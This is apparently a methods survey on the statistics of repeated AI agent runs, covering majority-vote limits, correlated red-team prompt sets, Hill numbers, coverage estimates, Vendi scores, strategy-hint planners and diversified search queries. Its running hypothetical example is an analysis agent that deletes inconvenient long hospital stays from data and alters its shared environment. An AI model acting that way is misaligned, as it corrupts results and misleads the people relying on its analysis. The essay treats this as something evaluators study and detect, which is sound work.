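Suppose a model's runs are independent, and each has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer to a problem and a 40% chance of giving a particular wrong answer. The remaining answers are all different. A vote among 100 runs chooses the correct answer only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 runs almost never does, because adding runs makes the vote more likely to choose the most common answer, which here is wrong.

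Bay and Yearick measured this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had answered each of 500 competition problems 256 times. A single answer was correct about 27% of the time. Voting, which selects the most common answer to each problem, was correct for 45% of the problems and stopped improving after about 64 answers per problem. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but more than half of the answers were correct for only 20%. Voting could exceed that 20% because wrong answers were often spread over many alternatives, so a correct answer could win with well under half of the votes.

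The ceiling of 1/r comes from differences in difficulty between problems, while this limit on voting comes from how a model's answers to one problem are distributed. A developer who can check answers automatically doesn't need to vote, and additional runs can keep producing correct answers.

### Test sets built from a few templates

Results from different prompts can also be correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. They often write a few templates and generate many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant is likely to refuse the others.

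The design-effect formula works here too, with the number of prompts per template in place of the number of runs per task. A weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With r = 0.1, ten prompts per template give a design effect of 1.9, and 25 give 3.4. If AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, had 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, it would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur assumed these correlations rather than measuring them, so the figures illustrate the possible loss and don't describe any real test set.

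According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives results for 328 prompts with five responses each, or 1,640 responses in total. In that report, four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is a meaningful rate for prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful, so the chance of a harmful response clearly depended on the prompt.

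### When runs of one task really do depend on each other

Bay and Yearick also tested whether repeated answers to the same problem were independent. The small Llama model had answered the 500 problems in five separate sessions. If the answers within a session had influenced each other or shared some temporary condition, a problem's success rate would have varied more between sessions than chance would explain. The extra correlation was only about 0.0007, which is negligible for ten answers but would make 256 answers equivalent to about 217 independent ones. The test covered only single responses from one model, and agent runs have more ways to affect each other.

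An evaluator can break independence by using the same random seed for every run. If the software is fully reproducible, the result is a hundred copies of one random draw. The trajectories look the same as those of an agent that never varies, but here the hundred runs count as only one sample, because another seed might have led to a different approach. A cache that stores complete responses has the same effect, since it returns the stored response whenever it receives the same request. A prompt cache doesn't cause this problem, because it only saves the work of processing the prompt, and the model still samples a new response.

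Shared memory lets one run influence later ones. If the hospital agent saves a note that the adjusted regression worked well, later runs that can read the note are more likely to choose that regression too. Twenty such runs give less information about the agent's preferences than twenty runs that each start with an empty memory.

Agents can also change their environment as they work, as Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluating agents. Suppose the third run of the hospital agent deletes the longest stays from the original table, and the evaluator doesn't restore it. The remaining seventeen runs then analyse the altered data. The tally would show one run that deleted records, but that run would have affected the conclusions of seventeen more.

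Runs can share the same conditions even when no run affects another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that user names, file paths and folder names in a test environment can change how an agent behaves. If these conditions stay fixed, the runs are still independent samples of the agent's behaviour under them. But because the runs share one setup, together they count as only one observation for conclusions about other computers or folder names.

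The prompts in a red-team test are often dependent by design, because a skilled tester uses each response to write the next prompt. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts as one trial. An independent repetition has to start over with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over.

Evaluators can look for hidden dependence by splitting their runs into batches with separate seeds, memories and copies of the environment, as was partly done in the five sessions with the Llama model. With a success rate of 70% and 20 runs per batch, chance alone gives the batch success rates a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A much larger spread means the runs within a batch share something besides the task. A small spread is weaker evidence, because the comparison can't reveal a condition shared by every batch.

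## How to count the distinct trajectories in a set of runs

The effective sample size measures how precisely a set of runs estimates an average. It doesn't measure how many different things the agent did, and someone looking for unusual approaches or trying to avoid duplicates needs that count. Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe a forest that contains ten species but consists almost entirely of one.

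### Effective numbers of kinds

The hospital agent's twenty runs fall into five approaches, with 14, 3, 1, 1 and 1 runs. Calling this "five approaches" makes the agent sound as varied as one that uses five approaches equally often. Ecologists avoid this problem by calculating the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the species they found.

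There is more than one such number, because people can disagree about how much a rare species should count. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that three popular measures of diversity belong to one continuous family, and that its members differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. If p₁ to p_S are the shares of the S kinds, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p₁^q + … + p_S^q)^(1/(1−q))

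At order 0, the formula counts the kinds, because every share raised to the power 0 is 1. At order 2, it becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. At order 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so we use the limit as q approaches 1, which is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy.

For the hospital agent, the shares are 0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.52, so the order-2 number is 1/0.52, or 1.92. The entropy is 0.984, so the order-1 number is e^0.984, or 2.67. As q grows without limit, only the most common kind matters, and the number falls toward 1/0.70, or 1.43. The table compares this agent with another that used two approaches ten times each.

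| Order | Hospital agent (14, 3, 1, 1, 1) | Other agent (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2 |
| Infinity | 1.43 | 2 |

The hospital agent is more varied at orders 0 and 1 and less varied at order 2 and above. Both rankings are correct, because the hospital agent has tried more approaches, but two of its runs picked at random are slightly more likely to use the same one.

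Order 0 suits a search for rare behaviour, where one example of a new approach matters as much as fourteen of an old one. Order 2 suits questions about duplication, because the sum of squared shares is the chance that two runs drawn at random, with replacement, use the same approach. If the same run cannot be drawn twice, 94 of the 190 pairs match, and the order-2 number becomes 190/94, or 2.02. Order 1 works as a general description. It weights each approach by its share, and for that reason Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, considers it the most fundamental of the family. An evaluator with no particular question can report several orders, as in the table.

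Some researchers report the entropy itself, which is harder to interpret. Jost compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Their entropies are 3 and 4 bits, although most people would call the second twice as diverse. Their Hill numbers are 8 and 16 at every order. Splitting every kind into two equal halves always doubles a Hill number. Jost calls Hill numbers "true diversities", a name that Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) consider misleading in *Is there a "true" diversity?*. Their objection seems reasonable for agents, since the choice of order depends on the evaluator's question.

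When the runs cover several tasks, the evaluator should calculate the variety within each task before averaging. An agent that always solves a given task the same way, but solves each of 50 tasks differently, has an effective number of 50 in the pooled runs and 1 within every task. At order 1, the evaluator can average the tasks' entropies and exponentiate the average. The pooled number then equals this within-task number multiplied by a number that measures how much the trajectories differ between tasks.

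### Approaches that haven't appeared yet

A set of runs usually misses some of an agent's rarer approaches, so the number of approaches observed tends to be too low. Suppose the hospital agent's true probabilities were exactly the shares in the tally. Another twenty runs would have a 36% chance of missing each of the three rarest approaches, and would contain 3.9 approaches on average instead of five. The order-1 number would be slightly less than 10% too low on average, and the order-2 number would be almost right. Ecologists see the same pattern in field data, where the number of species depends heavily on sample size, the order-1 number moderately and the order-2 number weakly, according to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*.

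The runs give some evidence about how often the agent uses approaches not yet seen. Three of the twenty runs used an approach that appears in none of the other nineteen. Any of the twenty could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last run showed a new approach was 3 in 20. The Good–Turing estimate applies the same reasoning to the next run. The probability that it uses an unseen approach is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of approaches seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. Here that is 0.15. The remaining 0.85 is the estimated coverage, the share of the agent's behaviour that belongs to approaches already seen.

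*On species richness and rarefaction* derives this estimate and gives a refinement that also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. No approach occurred exactly twice in the hospital example, so the refined estimate is also 0.15. The estimate is rough because there are so few runs, with a standard error of about 0.08 by a common approximation.

An estimate of the total number of approaches needs a further step. If many kinds have appeared once and few have appeared twice, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. An estimator called Chao1 turns this into a formula. In the version that also works when f₂ is zero, the estimated total is

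S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where S is the number of kinds observed. For the hospital agent this is 5 + (3 × 2)/2 = 8. Combined with the Good–Turing estimate, it suggests three unseen approaches that share a probability of 0.15, or 0.05 each.

The true number could be much larger, because the same 0.15 could be divided among 150 approaches with a probability of 0.001 each. Chao1 is therefore best read as an estimate of the minimum. *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration* treats it this way for one-hectare plots, where the estimated number of species was still rising even when statistically extrapolated to twice the sample size.

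Both estimates assume that the runs are independent, that the agent's probabilities stay the same from run to run, and that the evaluator has sorted every run into the correct kind. Sorting errors distort the estimates most when they create or remove a kind that has only one run.

| How the evaluator sorts the runs | Kinds seen | Chance that the next run is new | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the regression without long stays as an ordinary regression | 4 | 0.10 | 5 |
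| Original tally | 5 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Puts one of the fourteen regressions in a category of its own | 6 | 0.20 | 12 |

Moving one run to a different group changes the estimated total number of distinct trajectories from 8 to 5 or 12. Microbiologists have the same difficulty when a machine misreads a DNA sequence and the error looks like a rare new species. For twenty runs of an agent, the Good–Turing estimate is more useful than the estimated total, because moving one run changes it by only 0.05, less than its standard error of about 0.08. It gives the chance that the next run will take a new approach, but not what that approach would be, so it can't show whether the unseen behaviour is harmless.

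### Comparing sets of different sizes

More runs reveal more approaches, so an evaluator can't directly compare five approaches in twenty runs with four approaches in ten. One solution is to calculate how many approaches a random ten of the twenty runs would contain on average, a method ecologists call rarefaction. In a random ten of the hospital agent's twenty runs, each of the three approaches used only once has a 50% chance of appearing. The approach used three times has an 89% chance, and the ordinary regression always appears. The expected number is therefore 1.5 + 0.89 + 1, or about 3.4, so the agent with four approaches in ten runs showed slightly more variety at the same sample size.

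Comparing two agents on the same number of runs can greatly understate the difference in their variety. Suppose one agent has two equally likely approaches and another has 40. Twenty runs will almost certainly show both of the first agent's approaches but only about 16 of the second's, so the second agent will look eight times as varied when it is twenty times as varied. A sample large enough for a less diverse community may be too small for a more diverse one, which is the reason *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* gives for comparing samples at equal coverage.

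For 90% coverage, the second agent needs about 91 runs, which will show about 36 approaches. The first agent reaches the same coverage after three or four runs, which show 1.8 approaches on average. The ratio of approaches is now 20. Equal coverage works this neatly because each agent's approaches are equally likely, but it also makes comparisons fairer when some approaches are rarer than others. However, the evaluator has to estimate the coverage, and with twenty runs that estimate is rough.

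The choice of method also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal sample size suits someone who can run either agent only twenty times and wants to know which will show more approaches, while equal coverage suits someone who wants to know which agent has the larger repertoire. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* advises extrapolating the number of species to no more than two or three times the observed sample size, so twenty runs give little information about what a hundred would show.

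### Runs that are partly alike

Hill numbers treat two runs as either the same kind or completely different, so a regression with the long stays removed counts as just as different from an ordinary regression as a survival model does. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, object to the same assumption in ecology, where it makes six species of barnacle count as just as diverse as six very different animals.

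Their measures start with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of species. A species' ordinariness is its average similarity to an individual picked at random from the community. Diversity is the reciprocal of the average ordinariness, and the order q determines the kind of average. At order 2, diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly drawn individuals. If the similarity between any two different species is 0, the measures become the Hill numbers.

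Machine-learning researchers more often use the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced. For n runs, it takes four steps:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of runs and write the results in an n × n table K, with 1 for each run's similarity to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the resulting matrix. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarities group the runs.
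4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), leaving out any eigenvalue that is zero.

The last step is to compute the order-1 Hill number with eigenvalues in place of shares. For two runs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the runs have nothing in common (s = 0), both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If the runs are identical (s = 1), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. If s = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75.

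Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that when every similarity is 0 or 1 and the runs fall into clear groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares. The hospital agent then has eigenvalues of 0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and its Vendi score is again 2.67. If the evaluator instead rates the regression without long stays as 0.8 similar to the ordinary regressions, the score falls to 2.42. Pasarkar and Dieng also extend the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula.

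The Vendi score can detect variety that average similarity misses. Suppose each run uses either regression or matching, and either keeps or deletes the long stays. Two runs have a similarity of 1 if they agree on both choices, 0.5 if they agree on one, and 0 if they agree on neither. In one set of four runs, two use regression and keep the long stays, and the other two use matching and delete them. In a second set, each of the four combinations occurs once. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 for both. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, because the two choices vary independently in the second set.

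The score works only if none of the eigenvalues is negative, and a simple matching rule can break this condition. In the earlier example of three runs that read overlapping parts of a file, the second run matches the first and the third, but those two don't match each other. Counting a match as 1 and anything else as 0 gives eigenvalues of 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. The score can't be computed from these because it uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

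### Tool sequences, text and coded approaches

To calculate any of these similarities, an evaluator first has to reduce a long trajectory to a form that a program or a person can compare. Each way of reducing it introduces its own errors.

One option is to reduce each run to its sequence of tool names and compare runs by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The similarity is then 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer sequence. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, gives two short example sequences, (search, read, answer) and (search, code, test, answer). One replacement and one insertion turn the first into the second, so their similarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

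Tool sequences take little compute to compare and aren't affected by changes in wording, but their length can dominate the result. If two runs follow the same plan and share five steps, but one also opens three files and the other opens thirty, their edit-distance similarity is only 0.23. Merging repeated calls avoids this but hides an agent that is stuck in a loop. The similarity can also be too high, because two runs can use the same tools to do different things. A similarity matrix based on edit distance can also have negative eigenvalues, so an evaluator needs to check for them before calculating a Vendi score.

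The format of a log can hide differences between runs. Arigbabu built two versions of a study-planning agent, each with a different software framework and model, and ran each version once on three requests. Both versions had the same entropies for actions, tools and trajectories because the logging format recorded their work as the same five planning steps. Arigbabu points out that the matching entropies aren't evidence that the two systems behaved identically.

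For agents that act only by writing code, comparing the structure of the code is more informative than comparing tool names. Karouzos and colleagues did this for short programs. They broke each program into small fragments of its syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code fit together, and measured the share of fragments that two programs had in common. The method leaves out code that doesn't parse, so it misses some failed attempts.

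Another option is to compare runs using a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. This requires no decisions about what counts as a step, and it can pick up similarities that don't show up in tool names. But a shared topic raises the similarity, as it did for chatbot answers to the same request. Suppose ten runs use ten different approaches, but every pair has a similarity of 0.8 because all of them discuss hospital stays. Their Vendi score is 2.4. If ten runs use the same approach in slightly different words, with similarities of 0.95, the score is 1.3. The scores then range only from 1.3 for complete repetition to 2.4 for complete variety.

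A Vendi score computed from embeddings is hard to interpret without a reference. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares scores only when they come from the same embedding model, because the absolute value depends on the model. An evaluator can also score two reference sets on the same task, one of runs that a person has judged to use the same approach and one of runs that clearly use different approaches. Many embedding models read only the first few hundred tokens, so the score for long trajectories mostly reflects how the runs begin.

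Using several measures doesn't help if they all depend on the same embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues expect their Vendi scores and average distances to agree, because both come from one table of similarities. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which compares sets of solutions to mathematics problems, warns that agreement between two embedding measures isn't independent evidence of different strategies. *ISE* (2026) uses separate kinds of evidence for a dataset of agents operating a computer. The dataset's wording was about as varied as that of public instruction datasets, but its embeddings and the structure of its tool calls were more varied, which a measure of wording alone would have missed.

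In the third method, people read the runs and assign each one to an approach, as in the hospital tally. It is the only one of the three that starts from the evaluator's own question, but it is slow, people disagree, and the result depends on how finely they divide the approaches. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, show how much this division can matter. They calculated Hill numbers for coronavirus samples using two established systems for naming variants, and the two systems gave different levels of diversity and different trends over time.

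Some evidence suggests that embeddings can approximate human judgments of variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87% of the time on the diversity of sets of written proposals. The agreement could be lower for agents, because a trajectory's most important choice may be in one line of code, whereas proposals state their ideas openly. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) both calculates a Vendi score and has experts sort the tasks into groups. It counts only tasks that meet its standards for usefulness, so broken outputs don't raise the count. An evaluator of agents could likewise count the approaches among successful runs separately.

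A coded approach is the best choice for checking whether the hospital agent deletes inconvenient data. The deletion may be a single line in a run that otherwise looks like the fourteen ordinary regressions, so it may not appear in the tool sequence and may hardly change the embedding.

### Why effective numbers disagree

Different formulas can give very different results from the same similarities. Suppose every pair among ten runs has a similarity of 0.5. The table shows what several formulas give for these ten runs, and for a hundred runs with the same pairwise similarity.

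| Formula | Ten runs | A hundred runs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Leinster and Cobbold's measure, any order | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Vendi score of order 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary Vendi score, order 1 | 5.3 | 19.4 |
| Vendi score of order 0 | 10 | 100 |

The Vendi scores come from the eigenvalues, which for the ten runs are one of 0.55 and nine of 0.05. The large eigenvalue reflects what all the runs share, and the small ones reflect what is particular to each run. Order 2 gives the small eigenvalues little weight, order 1 gives them more, and order 0 counts each as a full kind.

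Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, notes a similar disagreement in work on price experiments. When all correlations equal ρ, the formula for combining estimates gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). A common count based on eigenvalues, equal to the order-2 Vendi score, gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²). The second result is larger when ρ is between 0 and 1, because ρ² is then smaller than ρ, and the two are equal when ρ is 0 or 1.

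The first two rows of the table agree only because both formulas use the average of all the pairwise values. In the first row, 0.5 must be the correlation between the runs' outcomes when the task is chosen at random, while in the other rows it is the similarity between trajectories. Putting trajectory similarity into the first formula gives a meaningless sample size. For a hundred independent runs of one task with an average similarity of 0.9, the formula gives 1.1, although all hundred runs count towards the agent's success rate on that task.

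The last two rows show that the ordinary Vendi score can also mislead by growing with the number of runs. At a constant similarity of 0.5, it keeps growing roughly with the square root of that number, because each new run adds a small difference of its own. In real data, *ISE* reports a score of 51.3 for samples of 500 and 61.6 for the whole dataset. Researchers who use the score therefore often equalise the sample size. Nielsen and colleagues had between a few hundred and tens of thousands of virus sequences per week, so they calculated scores for subsets of 100 and averaged them.

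Low orders are risky for the same reason. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, because these give more weight to rare items. With text embeddings of agent runs, almost every run differs a little in wording from every other, and a low order gives these differences extra weight as if they were rare approaches. Labeling each run by its approach first avoids this, because runs with the same label then have a similarity of exactly 1.

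### A check that can never pass

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy of AI agents governed by rules on a blockchain. They plan to test it by running each scenario ten times at a temperature of 0.1. They reasonably worry that runs at such a low temperature may be copies of each other, so they include a check of what they call the effective sample size.

For each scenario, the check scores each of the ten runs as 1 for success or 0 for failure, then counts the distinct scores. If the median count over all scenarios is below three, the protocol treats the runs as too similar. The scenarios are then repeated at a temperature of 0.3, and the new results become the main ones.

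Counting the distinct values in a set of zeros and ones gives 1 if all ten runs have the same outcome and 2 otherwise, so the median can never reach three. The runs will therefore fail the check however varied they are, and the results at a temperature of 0.1 can never be the main ones.

The paper's main text gives a different rule, which is to add runs if the effective number is below 80% of the number of runs. With ten runs the threshold is eight, and adding runs only raises it, while the effective number stays at two or less. Ruan and Zhang may have meant to compare each run's pattern of successes over many scenarios, which could give up to ten distinct patterns, but their formula applies to one scenario at a time. They haven't run the main experiments yet, so the error hasn't affected any results.

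Lowering the threshold to two wouldn't fix the check. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, ten independent runs will all succeed in about 60% of cases. The count is then 1, even though the runs are independent. A count of 2 wouldn't show that the trajectories differ in any interesting way either, since one run might fail because of a typing error. The check is meant to measure independence, variety and variation in outcomes with a single number, but it measures only variation in outcomes, and very crudely.

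An evaluator could check whether runs at a low temperature are copies by comparing their text or tool calls directly. To find out how precisely the runs estimate average success over many scenarios, the evaluator could use the intraclass correlation.

### A procedure

The following steps apply to repeated runs of one agent on one task.

1. Write down the question and the level at which two runs count as the same. If the question is about a success rate, use the ordinary sample size and stop here.
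2. Check that the runs started separately under the same conditions. Include every completed run, because repeating only the failed ones would make the approaches that tend to fail look more common. Decide in advance what to do with runs that a server error cut short.
3. Have at least two people sort the runs into approaches without seeing each other's labels, and report how often they agree. If there are too many runs to read, have them sort a random sample, and use it to test an automatic method.
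4. Publish the tally. Anyone can calculate a Hill number of any order from "14, 3, 1, 1, 1", but nobody can recover the tally from "2.67".
5. Report the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2, with the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows something new. Describe Chao1 as a rough minimum if you include it.
6. Before comparing two agents, bring their sets of runs to equal size or equal coverage.
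7. If partial similarity matters, add a Vendi score. State its order, the number of runs, and how you calculated the similarities, and give the scores of reference sets with known variety. Repeat the calculation with a different representation of the runs.
8. Calculate an interval by resampling whole runs.

The last step is to draw twenty runs at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effective number. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is roughly 1.2 to 3 for the hospital agent's order-2 number.

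Resampling pairs would make the interval far too narrow, about 1.8 to 2.4, because it treats the pairs as independent observations. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, but each run belongs to 19 of them, so one unusual run affects 19 pairs.

Resampling runs doesn't work for every measure. A resampled set can't contain an approach that the original runs missed, so the interval for the number of approaches can't extend above five. The Good–Turing estimate is more informative for that count. Resampling also lowers Vendi scores, because a run that appears twice in a resampled set is identical to its copy. For ten completely different runs, the average score falls from 10 to about 6. Drawing random halves of the set without repeats avoids the copies. The spread of their scores is often close to the standard error for the full set, although the scores themselves are for half as many runs.

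With many tasks, the resampling should follow the structure of the data by drawing tasks first, then runs within each task. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) similarly resamples families of models, then the simulations within each family. Its normalised Vendi score for sets of ten passages fell from 0.716 early in the conversations to 0.696 late in them, or from about 7.2 effective passages to 7.0. The 95% interval for the change in the normalised score was −0.038 to −0.003, so the decline was probably real but small.

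## Giving each run a different strategy

A tally of approaches can't show the ones the agent didn't take, and finding them with more ordinary runs is slow. If the hospital agent's true probabilities matched its tally, an evaluator would need an average of 37 runs to see all five approaches at least once. It can be faster to ask a model to list possible approaches and then assign a different one to each run with a strategy hint, which is a short instruction to try that approach.

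### One list instead of separate draws

Each ordinary run starts from scratch, so five runs of the hospital agent contain 2.2 different approaches on average. Only about one in 630 sets of five runs contains all five approaches.

When a model writes a list in one call, the earlier items are part of its input for the next one. Suppose it never repeats an approach but otherwise keeps the agent's proportions, which statisticians call drawing without replacement. Once the regression is on the list, the other four approaches share all of the probability, so the chance of matching similar patients rises from 15% to 50%, and the chance of each of the three rarest approaches rises from 5% to 17%. After five items, the list contains all five approaches. A real list may be less varied, since a model can also list five versions of the same regression.

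Verbalized Sampling uses a list in a similar way, but its items are finished answers. Whole runs are too long to list in one reply, so the model lists strategies instead, and the scaffold starts a separate run with each.

### The diversity planner

*From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* describes a simple version of this method, called a diversity planner. The paper is about replacing a team of cooperating agents with a single agent that follows written instructions. The researchers wanted to know when those instructions should include the team's fixed order of steps, which can guide the agent to a good method but can also keep it from trying a better one. To find out, they needed to see how the agent performed with different approaches, but ordinary runs mostly repeated the same few.

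The procedure has four steps:

1. The model behind the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, receives the problem and a request for N reasonable approaches.
2. The model writes a name and two to four sentences for each approach.
3. A program makes N copies of the problem and puts a different approach at the start of each, after the word "Hint".
4. The agent works on each copy in a separate run.

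The prompt requires every approach to be methodologically sound and includes the instruction "do not invent approaches just to fill the list". Approaches may be similar, for example the same method with different control variables. If a problem has only a few reasonable strategies, the model should write variations of those. Each description should name the method and the main steps but leave specific values to the agent. The prompt ends with a reminder not to solve the problem.

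The researchers attribute the repetition in ordinary runs to low-temperature sampling but don't give the temperature, saying only that the planner involved no additional change to temperature or top-p. Readers therefore can't tell how repetitive the ordinary runs should have been, or whether a higher temperature would have worked as well as the hints.

A hint can push an agent into a poor approach that it would otherwise avoid. The rule about soundness reduces this risk, but the same model writes the hints and carries them out. If it has learned something false about a statistical method, it may wrongly recommend the method and also misapply it. An expert can read a list of short descriptions in a few minutes and remove the bad ones before any run starts.

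The rule also excludes misconduct. Deleting the longest hospital stays without a good reason isn't sound, so a model that follows the prompt will leave it off the list. An evaluator looking for misconduct would have to change the prompt or write that hint by hand.

Other approaches are missing because the planner works only from the problem statement. If the agent opens the hospital table and finds many discharge dates missing, it has to decide what to do about them without a hint, because the hints were written before anyone knew of the problem. The hints also cover only the general method, so smaller choices vary no more than they would without hints. And the planner can't list an approach it doesn't connect with the problem. A second model could write another list, but different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, so the two lists may overlap.

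### Comparing differences in behaviour with differences in score

The researchers tested the planner with a statistic they call Behavior-Outcome Freedom, or F. To calculate it for one problem, they take every pair of runs and measure how much the two runs differ in behaviour and how much they differ in score. They rank the pairs by each measure and compute the correlation ρ between the two rankings. Then

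F = 1 − ρ

F is close to 0 if runs that behave differently also get different scores, close to 1 if the two rankings are unrelated, and above 1 if runs that behave differently tend to have more similar scores.

Suppose two runs of the hospital agent, A and B, use regression, and two others, C and D, use matching. A pair has a behaviour difference of 0 if both runs use the same method and 1 if they don't. An evaluator first gives a point to each run that uses regression, which an expert considers the right method here. The pairs that differ in method are then exactly those that differ in score, so ρ is 1 and F is 0.

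The evaluator then scores the same runs by how close their estimates are to the true effect. A and C get 0.9, and B and D get 0.5. Runs that used the same method now have different scores, while two of the four pairs that used different methods have equal scores. So ρ is −0.5 and F is 1.5.

The researchers found a similar contrast on textbook problems about cause and effect. F was 0.10 when the score depended on choosing the right method and 1.01 when it depended on numerical accuracy. Instructions with the fixed steps improved the choice of method by 19.6 points and reduced numerical accuracy by 10.3 points, on a scale adjusted for the room for improvement.

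To test the planner, they calculated F with and without hints for different numbers of problems and runs. Here they measured behaviour by removing the final answer from each trajectory and comparing embeddings of the rest. These are the values for choosing the right method:

| Problems and runs | F without planner | F with planner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 problems, 6 runs each | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 20 problems, 20 runs each | 0.53 | 0.55 |

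With 36 runs, the planner gave nearly the same value as 400 ordinary runs. At the reported average of $0.17 per run, 36 runs cost about $6 and 400 cost about $68. For numerical accuracy, both methods gave 0.85 with 400 runs. The hints therefore don't seem to have created a relationship between behaviour and score that ordinary runs lack.

The advantage with 36 runs could be due to chance. On the textbook problems, F had a standard deviation of 0.37 across six problems, so its average has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the difference between 0.42 and 0.52. Using the same problems with and without the planner would make the comparison more precise, but the researchers don't report an interval for the difference.

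F also doesn't count distinct trajectories. It was 0 in the example above, where the set had only two approaches, and it could be 0 for a set with many more. Fewer runs were enough to find how behaviour relates to score when the agent had hints, which suggests that hints cover its possible behaviour faster. A direct test would sort six hinted and six ordinary runs of the same problem by approach and compare the tallies, but the paper doesn't report one. The researchers say that the planner doesn't estimate how often the agent would take each approach on its own, which limits what hinted runs can show about ordinary use.

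Different approaches don't always lead to different results. The researchers also gave the agent hints for ten questions that it had to answer by writing a database query. On six of them, every run got the same accuracy score.

### Search agents that start with the same query

Agents that answer questions by searching the web make an important choice when they write their first query. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Parallel Sampling* that parallel runs often make this choice in the same way. The runs then retrieve the same documents, base their next queries on them, and fail together. The paper calls this anchor collapse.

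The distance between two first queries is 1 minus the fraction of their different words that appear in both. The logs include the queries "total number of articles published by Nature in 2020" and the same phrase without "total". They share eight of nine words, so the distance is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. Ordinary runs of the model Qwen3-8B had typical distances of around 0.2, even at a temperature of 1.

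Murali and colleagues ran an agent four times on each question from the GAIA benchmark. When all four runs failed, their first queries were usually similar and they had retrieved many of the same documents. When at least one run succeeded, the queries were more often varied. This pattern alone doesn't show that similar queries cause failure, because a question might have one obvious query and also be too difficult for any run to answer.

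One question asked for the NASA award number that supported a particular researcher's work on a paper linked from a news article. All four ordinary runs put the journalist, date, publication and researcher into a single query. They all found the same award number, which belonged to a different paper.

### Choosing the most different queries

Murali and colleagues propose DivInit, which changes only the first query of each run. In a single call, the model is prompted to approach the question from different angles and produces 16 candidate queries. A program keeps four of them and starts a run with each. The runs then continue as usual, independently of each other. With up to eight turns per run, this takes at most 29 model calls instead of 32, because one call replaces the four that would have produced the first queries.

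The program first picks the two candidates that are furthest apart. It then repeatedly adds the candidate c with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · (distance from c to the nearest query already chosen) − λ · (distance from c to the original question)

The parameter λ controls how much weight the program gives to a query's closeness to the question. Murali and colleagues set it to 0, so the program selects queries only by their distance from the nearest query already chosen.

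The same rule can choose strategy hints. Suppose an evaluator wants three hints from four candidates: an ordinary regression, a regression with one extra control variable, matching, and a survival model. If the ordinary regression and the survival model are furthest apart, the program picks them first. It then adds matching, which is at least 0.6 from both, and drops the regression with the extra control variable, which is only 0.1 from one of them.

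On the NASA question, three of the four DivInit runs found the right award. The next table gives the average pass@4, in percent, on five tests whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Model | Ordinary runs | DivInit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 36.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 46.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.0 | 50.2 | 5.2 |

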